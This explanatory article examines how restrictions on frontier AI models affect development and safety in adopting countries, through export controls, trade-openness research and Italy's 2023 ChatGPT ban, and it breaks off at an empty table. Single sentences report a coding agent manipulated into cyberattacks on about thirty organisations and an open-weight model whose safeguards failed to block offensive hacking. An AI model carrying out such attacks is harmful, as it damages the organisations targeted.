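# Effects of restricting access to frontier AI models on development and safety in adopting countries

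## What restricting access means, and why its effect is hard to measure

An access restriction is any rule or company decision that stops some countries, firms or people from using an artificial intelligence (AI) model that others may use. Most debate about these restrictions concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Today these are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent. Most other countries are adopting countries, which mainly use AI models built elsewhere.

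How easily people can be cut off from a model depends on how they access it. The leading American models run on computers that their developers control, and customers use them over the internet, so a developer can refuse a customer at short notice. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers produced by training), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy, which nobody can then recall.

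Governments and companies say they restrict access to keep hacking tools from hostile states and criminals, to hold on to a technical lead, or to stop rivals from copying a product. How the restrictions affect the people denied access is a separate, empirical question.

### Five kinds of restriction

A government can ban a model for its own residents, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. Such a ban usually blocks one product and leaves its competitors legal.

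A company block is a developer's own refusal to serve users because of their location or ownership. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not offer them in China or Russia. In September 2025 it extended the refusal to companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operate (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge may go to a foreign person or place. Controls on advanced chips restrict access to the hardware for training and running models, but people may still use any models they can reach online. The United States has controlled exports of such chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) added a rule on remote access, which WilmerHale's *US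 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving the chips. The rule targets China but also affects adopting countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

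An export control can also apply to a model or its weights. A control on weights stops a developer from sending the parameter file abroad. A control on the model can go further and forbid the developer to let any foreigner use it, as the US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the idea that giving access counts as exporting is new. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own control in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), Announcement No. 48. They proposed to add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted exports, with an exemption for technology that is already public, and required exporters to register in the meantime. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require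 a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on some public evaluation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated it as a draft in early December.

Staged release means giving a model to selected users before, or instead of, releasing it more widely. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in phases to give people time to assess it. The most prominent recent case is Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a selected group of mostly large American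 firms for defensive work, and said it would not make the model generally available.

A single firm can face several kinds of restriction at once, and they take effect at different speeds. A chip control may have little effect for years on a country that rents all its AI from abroad, whereas a company block affects that country's users the same day. For a country building data centres to sell computing power, the chip control is more serious.

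### Development and safety as outcomes

Development here covers output, skills, innovation and income. Output is what people and firms produce, in total or per hour. Skills are what people can do, and it matters whether they are tested with or without the AI tool. Innovation means new products, methods and scientific results. Income is what workers and owners earn, which may not rise with output if the gains go to a foreign supplier. One of the four can rise while another falls. For example, a student with a chatbot may hand in more exercises and learn less from each. Even a real gain on a task may not raise output across the economy. In software, Mosk notes, people still have to check and release what the tool helped to write.

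Safety also has four parts. Deliberate misuse means using a model for fraud, hacking or weapons. Errors in use cause unintended harm, for example when a doctor follows a model's wrong answer about a dose or a programmer ships insecure code that a model wrote. Unpatched security flaws are weaknesses that a software maker has not yet found or fixed. The fourth part is which model people use when they cannot get the one they wanted, and what safeguards it has, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent harmful use.

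A restriction can lower development by depriving people of a useful tool. Workers get no practice with it, start-ups lose the foreign models their products are built on, and firms that fear a cut-off may invest less even while they still have access. But a restriction can also help development, because it shelters local developers from competition and gives governments a reason to fund alternatives. RUSI expects restrictions to strengthen existing efforts of this kind, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, but doubts that they will bring real independence. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the gain is likely to be modest for small countries because training a frontier model costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much as it did a year earlier. They think such countries can control their data and run existing models themselves, but cannot train frontier models. Skills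 might also benefit if people who lose the tool keep practising the work themselves.

The main safety argument for restricting access is that if fewer people have a powerful model, fewer should be able to misuse it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work. The attack is also evidence against the effectiveness of company blocks, since Anthropic did not offer its service in China. A restriction may also prevent some errors in use, because people who do not consult a model cannot be misled by it.

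But restriction also deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think this loss will matter more in the future than it does now, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and missing updates. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists three likely consequences of severe restriction: informal use through unofficial channels ("shadow AI"), deeper dependence on foreign cloud providers, and a shift of demand to suppliers outside Western rules. Employees who use a chatbot in secret cannot ask colleagues to check how they use it, and developers cannot monitor users who switch to a downloaded model. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

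So theory alone settles neither the size of the effects nor, for several of the outcomes, their direction.

### Why plain comparisons mislead

The simplest test would compare people under a restriction with people free of it, but the result can be confounded, meaning that a third factor, such as income or political regime, affects both who is restricted and how they fare. For example, the countries that American AI companies refuse to serve might turn out to grow more slowly than others, but several of them are under sanctions, which could slow their growth even if AI did not exist.

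Project Glasswing illustrates how large such differences can be. Anthropic picked firms whose operating systems, browsers and network equipment much of the economy depends on, and attackers concentrate on widely used products. Mosk finds that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.8% of the publicly recorded flaws in these firms' software within two months, against 0.9% for other software. Someone who compared the two groups only after the launch might blame the new model for a gap that already existed.

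The effects of two restrictions can also be hard to separate. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releasing Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to new American limits on overseas data centres and to tighter measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Both affected the same developers at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the delays alone how much each contributed.

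Reverse causation means that the outcome influences the restriction. American policymakers have discussed curbs on Chinese models since Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to the best closed models, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the curbs are adopted, restriction will appear alongside rapid progress in cross-country data, and a reader could wrongly conclude that restriction speeds up progress. The Chinese draft would make progress a legal ground for restriction, since a place in the global top ten is one of its triggers.

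When companies evade a restriction, its measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing access completely would be. Chinese companies have rented computing power in Southeast Asia since the chip controls began. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard, via Nikkei Asia. A study that treated China as cut off from the chips would therefore measure the effect of only a partial cut-off.

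Switching to substitutes has a similar effect, though it doesn't break the rule. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Price accounts for some of that, so the figure shows that substitutes are available but is weak evidence of how many users switched because of a restriction. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, judged one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. A user who loses access to an American model and switches to DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore loses about eight months of progress, which is much less than losing access to AI altogether.

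The comparison group can change too. Independent researchers, who earn rewards by finding flaws in other companies' software, had no access to Mythos Preview. After the Glasswing firms began searching their own code with it, Mosk finds, researchers who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' products. Because of this spillover, the programme also increased the number of flaws found in outside firms' software, so comparing the two groups' totals will understate what access did for the firms that had it.

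### Difference-in-differences

Economists have a standard method for some of these problems. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the restricted group and subtracts the change in a comparable unrestricted group over the same period. With $Y$ for the outcome, $R$ for the restricted group and $C$ for the comparison group, the estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = (Y_{R,\text{after}} - Y_{R,\text{before}}) - (Y_{C,\text{after}} - Y_{C,\text{before}})$$

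Using changes removes every difference between the groups that stays constant, such as a richer economy or a larger software industry. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes whatever happened to both, such as a world recession. With many countries and periods, researchers usually estimate a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \delta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each country $i$, and $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each period $t$. $D_{it}$ equals 1 when country $i$ is under the restriction in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. $\delta$ is the number of interest.

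The method needs parallel trends: without the restriction, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If $Y^0$ is the outcome that would have occurred with no restriction, then on average

$$E[Y^0_{R,\text{after}} - Y^0_{R,\text{before}}] = E[Y^0_{C,\text{after}} - Y^0_{C,\text{before}}]$$

Researchers cannot directly check whether the restricted and comparison groups would have moved together without the restriction, because they cannot observe that outcome. They instead check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Mosk's study is a useful model, though its treatment is access rather than restriction, and its main comparison group is Chinese firms, which could not get Mythos Preview. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Partly for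 this reason, Chinese firms publish fewer flaws than American ones. This does not bias the estimate as long as the proportional gap between the groups would have stayed the same without Glasswing.

A tightening of the Chinese rules in April 2026 would have distorted the comparison, so Mosk looked for signs of one. If the rules had tightened, Chinese firms should have published fewer of their own flaws and outsiders a larger share, but neither happened. Mosk also repeated the analysis as if the launch had come a year earlier and found no effect at that date, as a sound comparison should. These checks make the assumption of parallel trends more plausible, but they cannot establish how the trends would have continued without the launch.

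The "before" period also has to end before a change in access begins to have effects. Some Glasswing partners already had the model in March 2026, a month before the announcement, so Mosk measures changes from February. The Chinese draft could cause a worse version of this problem because, as ChinaTalk points out, developers have an incentive to rush out large open models before the rules become final. Releases would then rise just before the rules and fall just after, so a simple before-and-after count would exaggerate the rules' effect.

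### Instrumental variables

Often the interesting quantity is the effect of using AI, and people choose how much to use it. Eager users may be more productive to begin with. An instrumental variable is a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the factor under study, and it lets researchers set aside the part of AI use that people chose for themselves. Let $A_i$ be person $i$'s use of AI, $Y_i$ that person's output, and $Z_i$ an instrument that is either 1 or 0:

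$$A_i = \pi_0 + \pi_1 Z_i + v_i$$

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + u_i$$

The terms $v_i$ and $u_i$ stand for all other influences. The estimate of $\beta_1$, the effect of use on output, is the difference in average output between people with $Z=1$ and people with $Z=0$, divided by the difference in their average use:

$$\hat{\beta}_1 = \frac{\bar{Y}_{Z=1} - \bar{Y}_{Z=0}}{\bar{A}_{Z=1} - \bar{A}_{Z=0}}$$

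The instrument must change use, so $\pi_1$ cannot be zero, which data can confirm. It must also be unrelated to the other influences on output in $u_i$, which has to be argued for. A country's friendliness with Washington would be a poor instrument. It would predict access to American models quite well, but friendly countries also get more American trade and investment, which raise output independently of AI. A natural experiment, an event that changes access for reasons unrelated to the outcome, is a better instrument. If the effect differs between people, the ratio gives the average effect for those whose use the instrument changed, provided that all of those changes were in the same direction.

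### An invented example

In a made-up example, one country bans an AI tool and a similar country does not. Output per worker is 100 in both countries before the ban.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned country | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| Comparison country | 100 | 101 | +1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is $-3 - 1 = -4$. Had the banned country followed its neighbour, it would have reached 101.

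These 4 points are an average over all workers, most of whom never touched the tool. Suppose 20% of workers used it before the ban, and half of those got around the ban, say with software that disguises their location. Then the ban cut off only 10% of the workforce. If those workers account for the whole loss, each of them lost

$$\frac{4}{0.20 \times 0.5} = 40$$

points of output, or 40% of what an average worker produced before the ban. The calculation is the instrumental-variable ratio again, with the ban as the instrument: output fell by 4, the share of workers using the tool fell by 0.10, and the ratio is 40.

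That last step depends on several assumptions. The estimate of −4 must be correct, which requires parallel trends and a comparison country unaffected by the ban. Workers who evaded the ban must have lost no output or time, and workers who never used the tool must not have produced less because their colleagues lost it. The ban must not have affected output in any other way, such as by deterring investors. Use of the tool in the comparison country must have stayed level, which is a strong assumption for a technology that is spreading quickly. Finally, the 40 points equal 40% of the affected workers' own output only if those workers had average output before the ban; if they produced twice the average, they lost 20%.

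The result also depends heavily on the evasion rate, which is hard to observe because evaders have reason to hide. If a quarter of users evaded the ban, the implied loss is about 27%; if three quarters did, it is 80%. At nine in ten the formula gives 200%, which is impossible for workers with average output, so some other assumption would have to be wrong. The scaling that turns the −4 into a 40% loss also turns a standard error of 2 points into 20. The usual 95% range then runs from about 1% to 79%, even if the share of workers cut off is known exactly.

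### Why safety is harder to measure

Effects on safety are harder to measure than effects on output, because workers produce output every day while serious safety incidents are rare. Suppose a country, again invented, suffers two grave AI-assisted attacks a year on average. If attacks occur independently, chance alone will produce a year with one or none about 41% of the time, so it would be almost impossible to tell from a single year whether a restriction had halved the risk or the country had been lucky. Very large data sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Mosk uses some 177,000 recorded software flaws, and attackers exploited only about 1% of them within two or three months of publication.

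Harm also crosses borders. If someone in a restricted country attacks a hospital in an unrestricted one, a comparison of incidents by country will count the damage under the unrestricted country.

Researchers count only reported incidents. If $N$ incidents occur and a fraction $p$ of them is reported, the number of reports is $R = pN$, so a change in $R$ may come from either factor. For example, the count of software flaws can rise because the software is worse or because the searching is better. Mosk notes that the data cover only disclosed flaws and cannot show whether users installed the fixes.

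A constant difference in reporting between two countries does not necessarily bias a comparison of changes, as the example of the Chinese disclosure rules showed. The comparison becomes unreliable when the restriction itself changes $p$. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign while the attackers were using a model on its own service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attempts at misuse a year on a service that detects 60% of them, producing 60 reports. After a restriction there are 110 attempts, half still on that service and half on downloaded models, where only 10% are detected. Reports fall to about 38, a drop of more than a third, even though attempts have risen by a tenth.

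Researchers can test the models themselves instead of waiting for incidents. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used hacking tasks, including 41 real flaws in widely used browser software. But the testers wanted to measure each model's full capability, so they ran the American closed models with system-level safeguards turned off, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. To learn how a user's switch to a downloaded model affects safety, researchers would have to compare that model with the closed one as its developer normally serves it, including refusals and monitoring.

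## Trade openness and growth: what cross-country studies can show

Economists have argued for decades about whether countries that restrict foreign trade grow more slowly. The effect is hard to isolate because governments choose how open to be, and open and closed countries differ in many other ways that affect growth. Estimating the effects of AI access poses a similar problem. The studies below concern foreign goods and foreign scientific research, not access to AI models, so they serve only as comparisons.

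### How Sachs and Warner measured openness

Sachs and Warner (1995), in *Economic Reform and the Process of Global Integration*, sorted most of the world's countries into open and closed. They called a country closed if it met at least one of five conditions:

- Nontariff barriers, mainly import quotas, covered 40% or more of its trade.
- Its average tariff was 40% or more.
- Its currency traded on the black market at 20% or more below the official rate, on average, during the 1970s or the 1980s.
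- It had a socialist economic system.
- The state held a monopoly on major exports.

The black-market condition is included because a government that rations foreign currency limits imports by leaving importers without the means to pay for them. The main growth comparison counted a country as open only if it stayed open throughout the 1970s and 1980s, so Mexico, which opened in 1986, was classed as closed.

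Sachs and Warner found that income per person grew by 4.49% a year in open developing countries between 1970 and 1989, against 0.69% in closed ones. Over twenty years, those rates multiply income by 2.4 and 1.15. Eleven of the fifteen open developing countries grew by more than 3% a year, compared with four of the seventy-four closed ones. In a regression that controlled for initial income, schooling, investment and political instability, the open countries still grew 2.45 percentage points a year faster. Because the regression held investment constant, that figure may leave out part of the effect, as open countries also invested more (by 5.4% of GDP).

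They also found that poor countries caught up with rich ones only within the open group. In that group, a country twice as rich as another in 1970 grew about 0.95 percentage points a year more slowly. Their explanation was that poor countries can import capital and modern technology from richer ones if they trade.

Sachs and Warner considered reverse causation too. Of the fifteen countries that were open after the Second World War and then closed, twelve grew faster while open. So it is hard to argue that governments generally closed their economies because growth was poor.

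### What else the measure picked up

Rodríguez and Rodrik (2001), in *Trade Policy and Economic Growth*, reviewed this study and several others. They objected that many measures of openness were poor measures of trade barriers or were correlated with other causes of slow growth. They found that most of the Sachs–Warner measure's statistical power came from two of its five conditions, the black-market rate and the export monopoly. Tariffs and quotas, the most direct measures of trade policy, contributed little.

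A large gap between the official and black-market exchange rates can come from inflation, a debt crisis or general misgovernment as well as from a wish to keep imports out. The export monopoly condition put much of sub-Saharan Africa in the closed group, because governments there relied heavily on such monopolies. The estimated effect of closure therefore included the effects of anything else that held African economies back, such as disease or poor roads.

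Sachs and Warner's own paper contains evidence for the objection. In a footnote, they concede that open trade went together with other market reforms, which makes its separate contribution hard to identify. Another footnote shows that every country they marked for extreme political conditions, such as coups, prolonged war or severe repression, was also closed to trade. Every country where annual inflation passed 100% in any year of the period was closed too. The data included no open country with a coup or runaway inflation to compare with the closed ones, which limits how well a regression can adjust for these differences.

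Rodríguez and Rodrik plotted growth between 1975 and 1994 directly against average tariffs, and then against the coverage of nontariff barriers. Both plots showed only a slight downward slope that could easily have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that barriers are harmless, because both measures have flaws. Rodríguez and Rodrik acknowledge that an average tariff weighted by imports understates the highest tariffs, because they keep out the goods they apply to and so get little weight. An index of AI access weighted by usage would have the same defect, because a model that is completely blocked in a country has no recorded use there and would get no weight.

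### Geography as an instrument

Frankel and Romer tried to address the problem in *Does Trade Cause Growth?* (1999) by using a country's location as an instrumental variable, assuming that location affects income only through trade. Belgium borders large markets and New Zealand does not, and neither country's location is a result of its current income.

They began with pairs of countries. For each pair they related the trade between country $i$ and country $j$, as a share of $i$'s GDP, to the distance $D_{ij}$ between them and to other geographic facts $G_{ij}$, such as the size of the two countries and whether they share a border or lack a coast:

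$$\ln\left(\frac{T_{ij}}{Y_i}\right) = a + b \ln D_{ij} + c\,G_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

They then used the estimated coefficients to predict how much each pair would trade on geography alone, and added up the predictions for each country:

$$\hat{T}_i = \sum_{j} \exp\left(\hat{a} + \hat{b} \ln D_{ij} + \hat{c}\,G_{ij}\right)$$

Finally, they estimated the effect of trade on income per person, using $\hat{T}_i$ as the instrument for actual trade. They held population and land area constant because large countries do more of their trade internally and size might also affect income in other ways.

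Frankel and Romer estimated that trade had a large effect on income, and found no sign that the ordinary correlation between the two had overstated it. Other researchers have since built instruments in the same way for foreign aid, immigration and the spread of knowledge, as Deij, Madsen and Puzzello recount in *Are Instruments Generated from Geographic Characteristics in Bilateral Relationships Valid?*

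But location may affect income by other routes. Many rich countries lie close together in Europe, far from the equator, so the formula predicts a lot of trade for them. Countries far from the equator also tend to have less tropical disease, and many have had stable legal institutions for longer. If $u_i$ stands for all such influences on income, then in a large sample the estimate approaches

$$\beta + \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{T}_i, u_i)}{\text{Cov}(\hat{T}_i, T_i)}$$

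where $\beta$ is the true effect and $T_i$ is actual trade. The second term is positive if countries with high predicted trade also have better health or institutions, and the method then credits trade with their effect. Rodríguez and Rodrik added distance from the equator and measures of institutions to the regression, and *Trade and Income*, a later study by the economist James Feyrer, takes as its starting point their finding that Frankel and Romer's result did not survive.

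### Distances that change

Feyrer (2019), in *Trade and Income*, used the growth of air freight to estimate the effect of trade on income. A ship from Japan to Germany has to go around southern Asia, whereas an aeroplane can fly much more directly. As aircraft improved, trade grew more between countries with a short air route compared with their sea route than between countries whose two routes were similar in length. Predicted trade therefore changed over time, by different amounts in different countries, so Feyrer could include a constant for each country, which absorbs the effects of fixed characteristics such as latitude and colonial history. The estimated elasticity of income with respect to trade was roughly one half, which means that 10% more trade raises income by about 5%. Differences in predicted trade growth could explain about 17% of the variation in income growth across countries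 between 1960 and 1995.

This answers the objection about the equator as long as the effect of latitude does not change over time. If tropical countries grew faster or slower than others during those decades for some other reason, such as better control of malaria, the country constants would not remove that difference. Aeroplanes also carry managers, engineers and tourists, so some of the estimated effect of trade may come from travel and the ideas travellers bring.

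Feyrer's study of the Suez Canal avoids this second difficulty. Egypt closed the canal during the war of June 1967, and it stayed closed until 1975. Ships between India and Britain had to sail around Africa, while the route between Brazil and the United States stayed the same length. Few of the affected countries had any part in the war, so their growth can hardly have caused the closure. In *Distance, Trade, and Income*, Feyrer (2009) estimated that a 10% cut in sea distance raises trade by about 5%, and that each extra dollar of trade raises income by about 25 cents. Income took four to five years to reach its new level. In the published version (Feyrer 2021), the response of trade to distance was about half as large as studies that compare countries at a single date usually find.

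In a country whose trade equals half its income, a 10% increase in trade equals 5% of income. At the Suez study's 25 cents per dollar of trade, that would raise income by 1.25%, compared with about 5% in the air-freight study. Part of the gap may arise because planes carry more than goods. Only sea distance changed at Suez, and Feyrer concludes that the effect came entirely from trade in goods, not from technology transfer, tourism or foreign investment. That makes the Suez result more convincing as evidence about trade but less useful for AI, because access to a foreign model is more like technology transfer than trade in goods.

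Feyrer's studies also concern the volume of trade, whereas an access restriction is a policy. Frankel and Romer warned against applying their estimate to trade policy. A government may impose a tariff to correct a market failure or to enrich its allies, and the tariff's effect on growth can differ from that of a longer sea route that cuts trade by the same amount.

### Where the debate stands

Researchers have since returned to studying trade policy, with better data. *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (Irwin 2025) surveys studies of countries that cut their import barriers, mostly during a wave of reform between 1985 and 1995. Some studies compare a country's growth before and after its reform. Others use synthetic control, which compares the reforming country with a weighted average of countries that did not reform, chosen to match it closely before the reform, and measures how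 far the two diverge afterward. Still others examine individual countries to find out how lower barriers affect growth. Irwin concludes that reform raised growth on average, though the size of the effect varied widely between countries, and that economists have less reason to be agnostic than they had in 2000.

In an earlier version, *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth* (2020), Irwin pointed out that China, India, Vietnam, Cambodia and Bangladesh counted as closed when Sachs and Warner wrote, so later researchers have been able to study what happened as they opened. China was already a difficult case for the 1995 classification because it was growing fast while meeting several of the conditions for a closed economy. Sachs and Warner replied that private and foreign firms in its coastal zones could import their materials almost duty-free. In effect, China was open to the firms that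 mattered most for its exports.

Comparing a country with its own past can overstate the effect of opening to trade, because most developing countries in Sachs and Warner's data opened after a debt crisis, very high inflation or some other upheaval. Economies often recover from a crisis whatever the government does, so growth after a reform may include a rebound that the reform didn't cause. Synthetic control helps only if the comparison countries had been through similar crises.

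### French cotton and wartime science

Two historical studies come closer to the question of lost access because both examine cases where war cut people off from something foreign. Their results suggest opposite effects.

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied cotton spinning in the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815. Britain had mechanised first, and its cheap yarn made it hard for French mills to compete. The wartime blockade closed the direct routes across the Channel, so smugglers took British goods by longer routes, which raised their cost much more in the north of France than in the south. Juhász used a form of difference-in-differences to compare the change in mechanised spinning capacity across regions with the change in their protection from British competition. Regions that became better protected added more capacity.

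The gains outlasted the war. According to Juhász's earlier abstract, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, firms in regions with more spinning capacity after the war were more productive thirty years later, and French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after it ended. Juhász (2014), in an early version of the study, reports that in 1850 France and Belgium, which the blockade had protected, still had larger spinning industries than continental countries it had not protected. Regions with more spinning capacity also produced more industrial value per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not afterwards.

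Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied scientists during and after the First World War. The war split science into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and after 1918 Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues. Citations to recent foreign research fell. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less similar, as measured by latent semantic analysis, which statistically compares texts by the words they tend to share.

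Scientists who cite the best recent work also write more influential papers, but this alone does not show that access helped them. In a VoxEU column, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger give the example of the brilliant physicists behind quantum mechanics, who mostly cited one another. World War I allowed a better comparison because it disrupted access to foreign research. Some scientists worked in fields where most of the leading research came from abroad, and others in fields where it came from home. Comparing the changes in the two groups' output removes the effects of wartime hardships that hit both equally, but not of those that fell more heavily on the fields that relied on foreign work, for example if armies recruited more scientists from those fields.

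After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%, and the most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

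### A competitor for some, an input for others

Juhász's finding fits the infant-industry argument, which holds that a young industry may need temporary protection while it learns to compete. Rodríguez and Rodrik set out a simple version of it. A country divides its labour between farming and manufacturing, and $n_t$ is the share of workers in manufacturing at time $t$. Manufacturing produces $M_t n_t^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is labour's share of value added, and its productivity $M_t$ rises with experience:

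$$\dot{M}_t = \delta M_t n_t^{\alpha}$$

The parameter $\delta$ is the speed of learning. Every manufacturer benefits from the learning of all the others, so no single firm has enough reason to expand for the sake of it. A tariff makes manufacturing more profitable and draws workers in. If $\lambda_t$ is manufacturing's share of national output, with goods valued at world prices, total output grows at the rate

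$$\hat{Y}_t = \left[\lambda_t + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(\lambda_t - n_t)\right]\delta n_t^{\alpha}$$

Without a tariff, $\lambda_t$ equals $n_t$, the second term is zero, and a larger manufacturing sector means faster growth. A tariff raises $n_t$ and speeds up learning, but it also pushes $\lambda_t$ below $n_t$, because the extra workers produce goods worth less on the world market than the crops they would have grown. This makes the second term negative. In Rodríguez and Rodrik's numerical example, growth rises with the tariff up to a point and then falls.

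The model leaves out firms that need the foreign product as an input. In France, British yarn competed with what the spinners sold, so the blockade gave them customers and experience by keeping it out. The spinners must still have been able to get spinning machines, because the industry mechanised. Scientists, by contrast, used foreign papers as an input to their own work. Losing access to those papers did not give them a larger market, and they could not quickly reproduce foreign discoveries themselves. The blockade also hurt businesses that used British goods as inputs, such as weavers who would have bought cheap British yarn, but figures on spinning capacity do not include their losses.

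A frontier AI model competes with local developers but is an input for nearly everyone else who uses it, and adopting countries have far more users than developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that local developers produce 0.5% of national output and firms using foreign models produce 20%. If blocking those models lowered the firms' output by 1%, national output would fall by 0.2%, and the developers would have to grow by 40% to make up for it. They might do so over many years if they learned enough while protected, but few adopting countries can afford to train a frontier model.

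Juhász is cautious about applying her results today. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that the argument for protection works only for countries behind the technological frontier. Adopting countries meet that condition. However, she added that multinational firms now move technology and people across borders far more easily, so a country may catch up quickly without protection.

### Applying the trade evidence to AI

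The result on wartime science is the most relevant to research, where a small difference in quality can matter a great deal. It is a reason to doubt that a scientist loses little by switching to the second-best model. But the analogy is loose, because a scientist in 1916 needed particular discoveries to build on, while someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can get much the same service from several models.

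The main lesson of the dispute over the Sachs–Warner measure for research on AI access is that it is better to test each restriction separately, as Rodríguez and Rodrik did with tariffs. A single index of AI openness that combined national bans, company blocks and chip controls could predict growth without showing which restriction was responsible, or whether sanctions and poor government explained the link instead.

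The short period available to study is a further obstacle. Sachs and Warner used two decades of growth data, and even the fairly simple shock at Suez took four to five years to have its full effect on incomes. ChatGPT, the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass audience, appeared only in late 2022, and companies have repeatedly changed their models and their lists of supported countries since.

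There are also too few countries. Suppose that losing access lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, and that countries' average growth over three years varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 10 restricted countries and 100 unrestricted ones, the standard error of the difference is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.66$$

which is more than twice the effect itself. Even with an unlimited number of comparison countries, it would take about 178 restricted ones to bring the standard error down to 0.15, half the size of the effect. The world has fewer than 200 countries.

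## Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Cross-country data on AI access are too limited to reveal an effect on growth, but daily records of individual workers can show what happens just after they lose a tool. Such records exist for Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Unlike the evidence from the trade studies, they directly concern access to an AI model.

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that the Garante saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The Garante also opened an investigation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Italians regained access on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the Garante's concerns.

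Researchers treat the ban as a natural experiment because the authority acted on privacy grounds unrelated to how Italian workers were doing. The order was sudden, so few people could prepare. Other EU countries had the same privacy law but kept ChatGPT, which makes them a reasonable comparison group. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) adds that the ban took effect for everyone in Italy on the same day, which avoids the bias that arises when eager users adopt a tool first.

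The ban covered only ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard also remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. The second account is more convincing because it gives specific launch dates. Italians could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and instructions for doing so soon appeared online.

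### The studies

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub logs the time of every action on public projects. Programmers save changes as "commits" and propose them to a project in a "pull request", which the project's owners can accept ("merge"). An "issue" is a reported bug or a suggested improvement, and a "release" is a version packaged for others to install.

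Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the ban and later replaced it with their larger 2024 study. Bonabi and colleagues followed developers for longer. All three GitHub studies use difference-in-differences, with developers in other EU countries as the comparison group. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines stock prices instead, and *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the work of financial analysts.

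| Study | Sample | Comparison | Window | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
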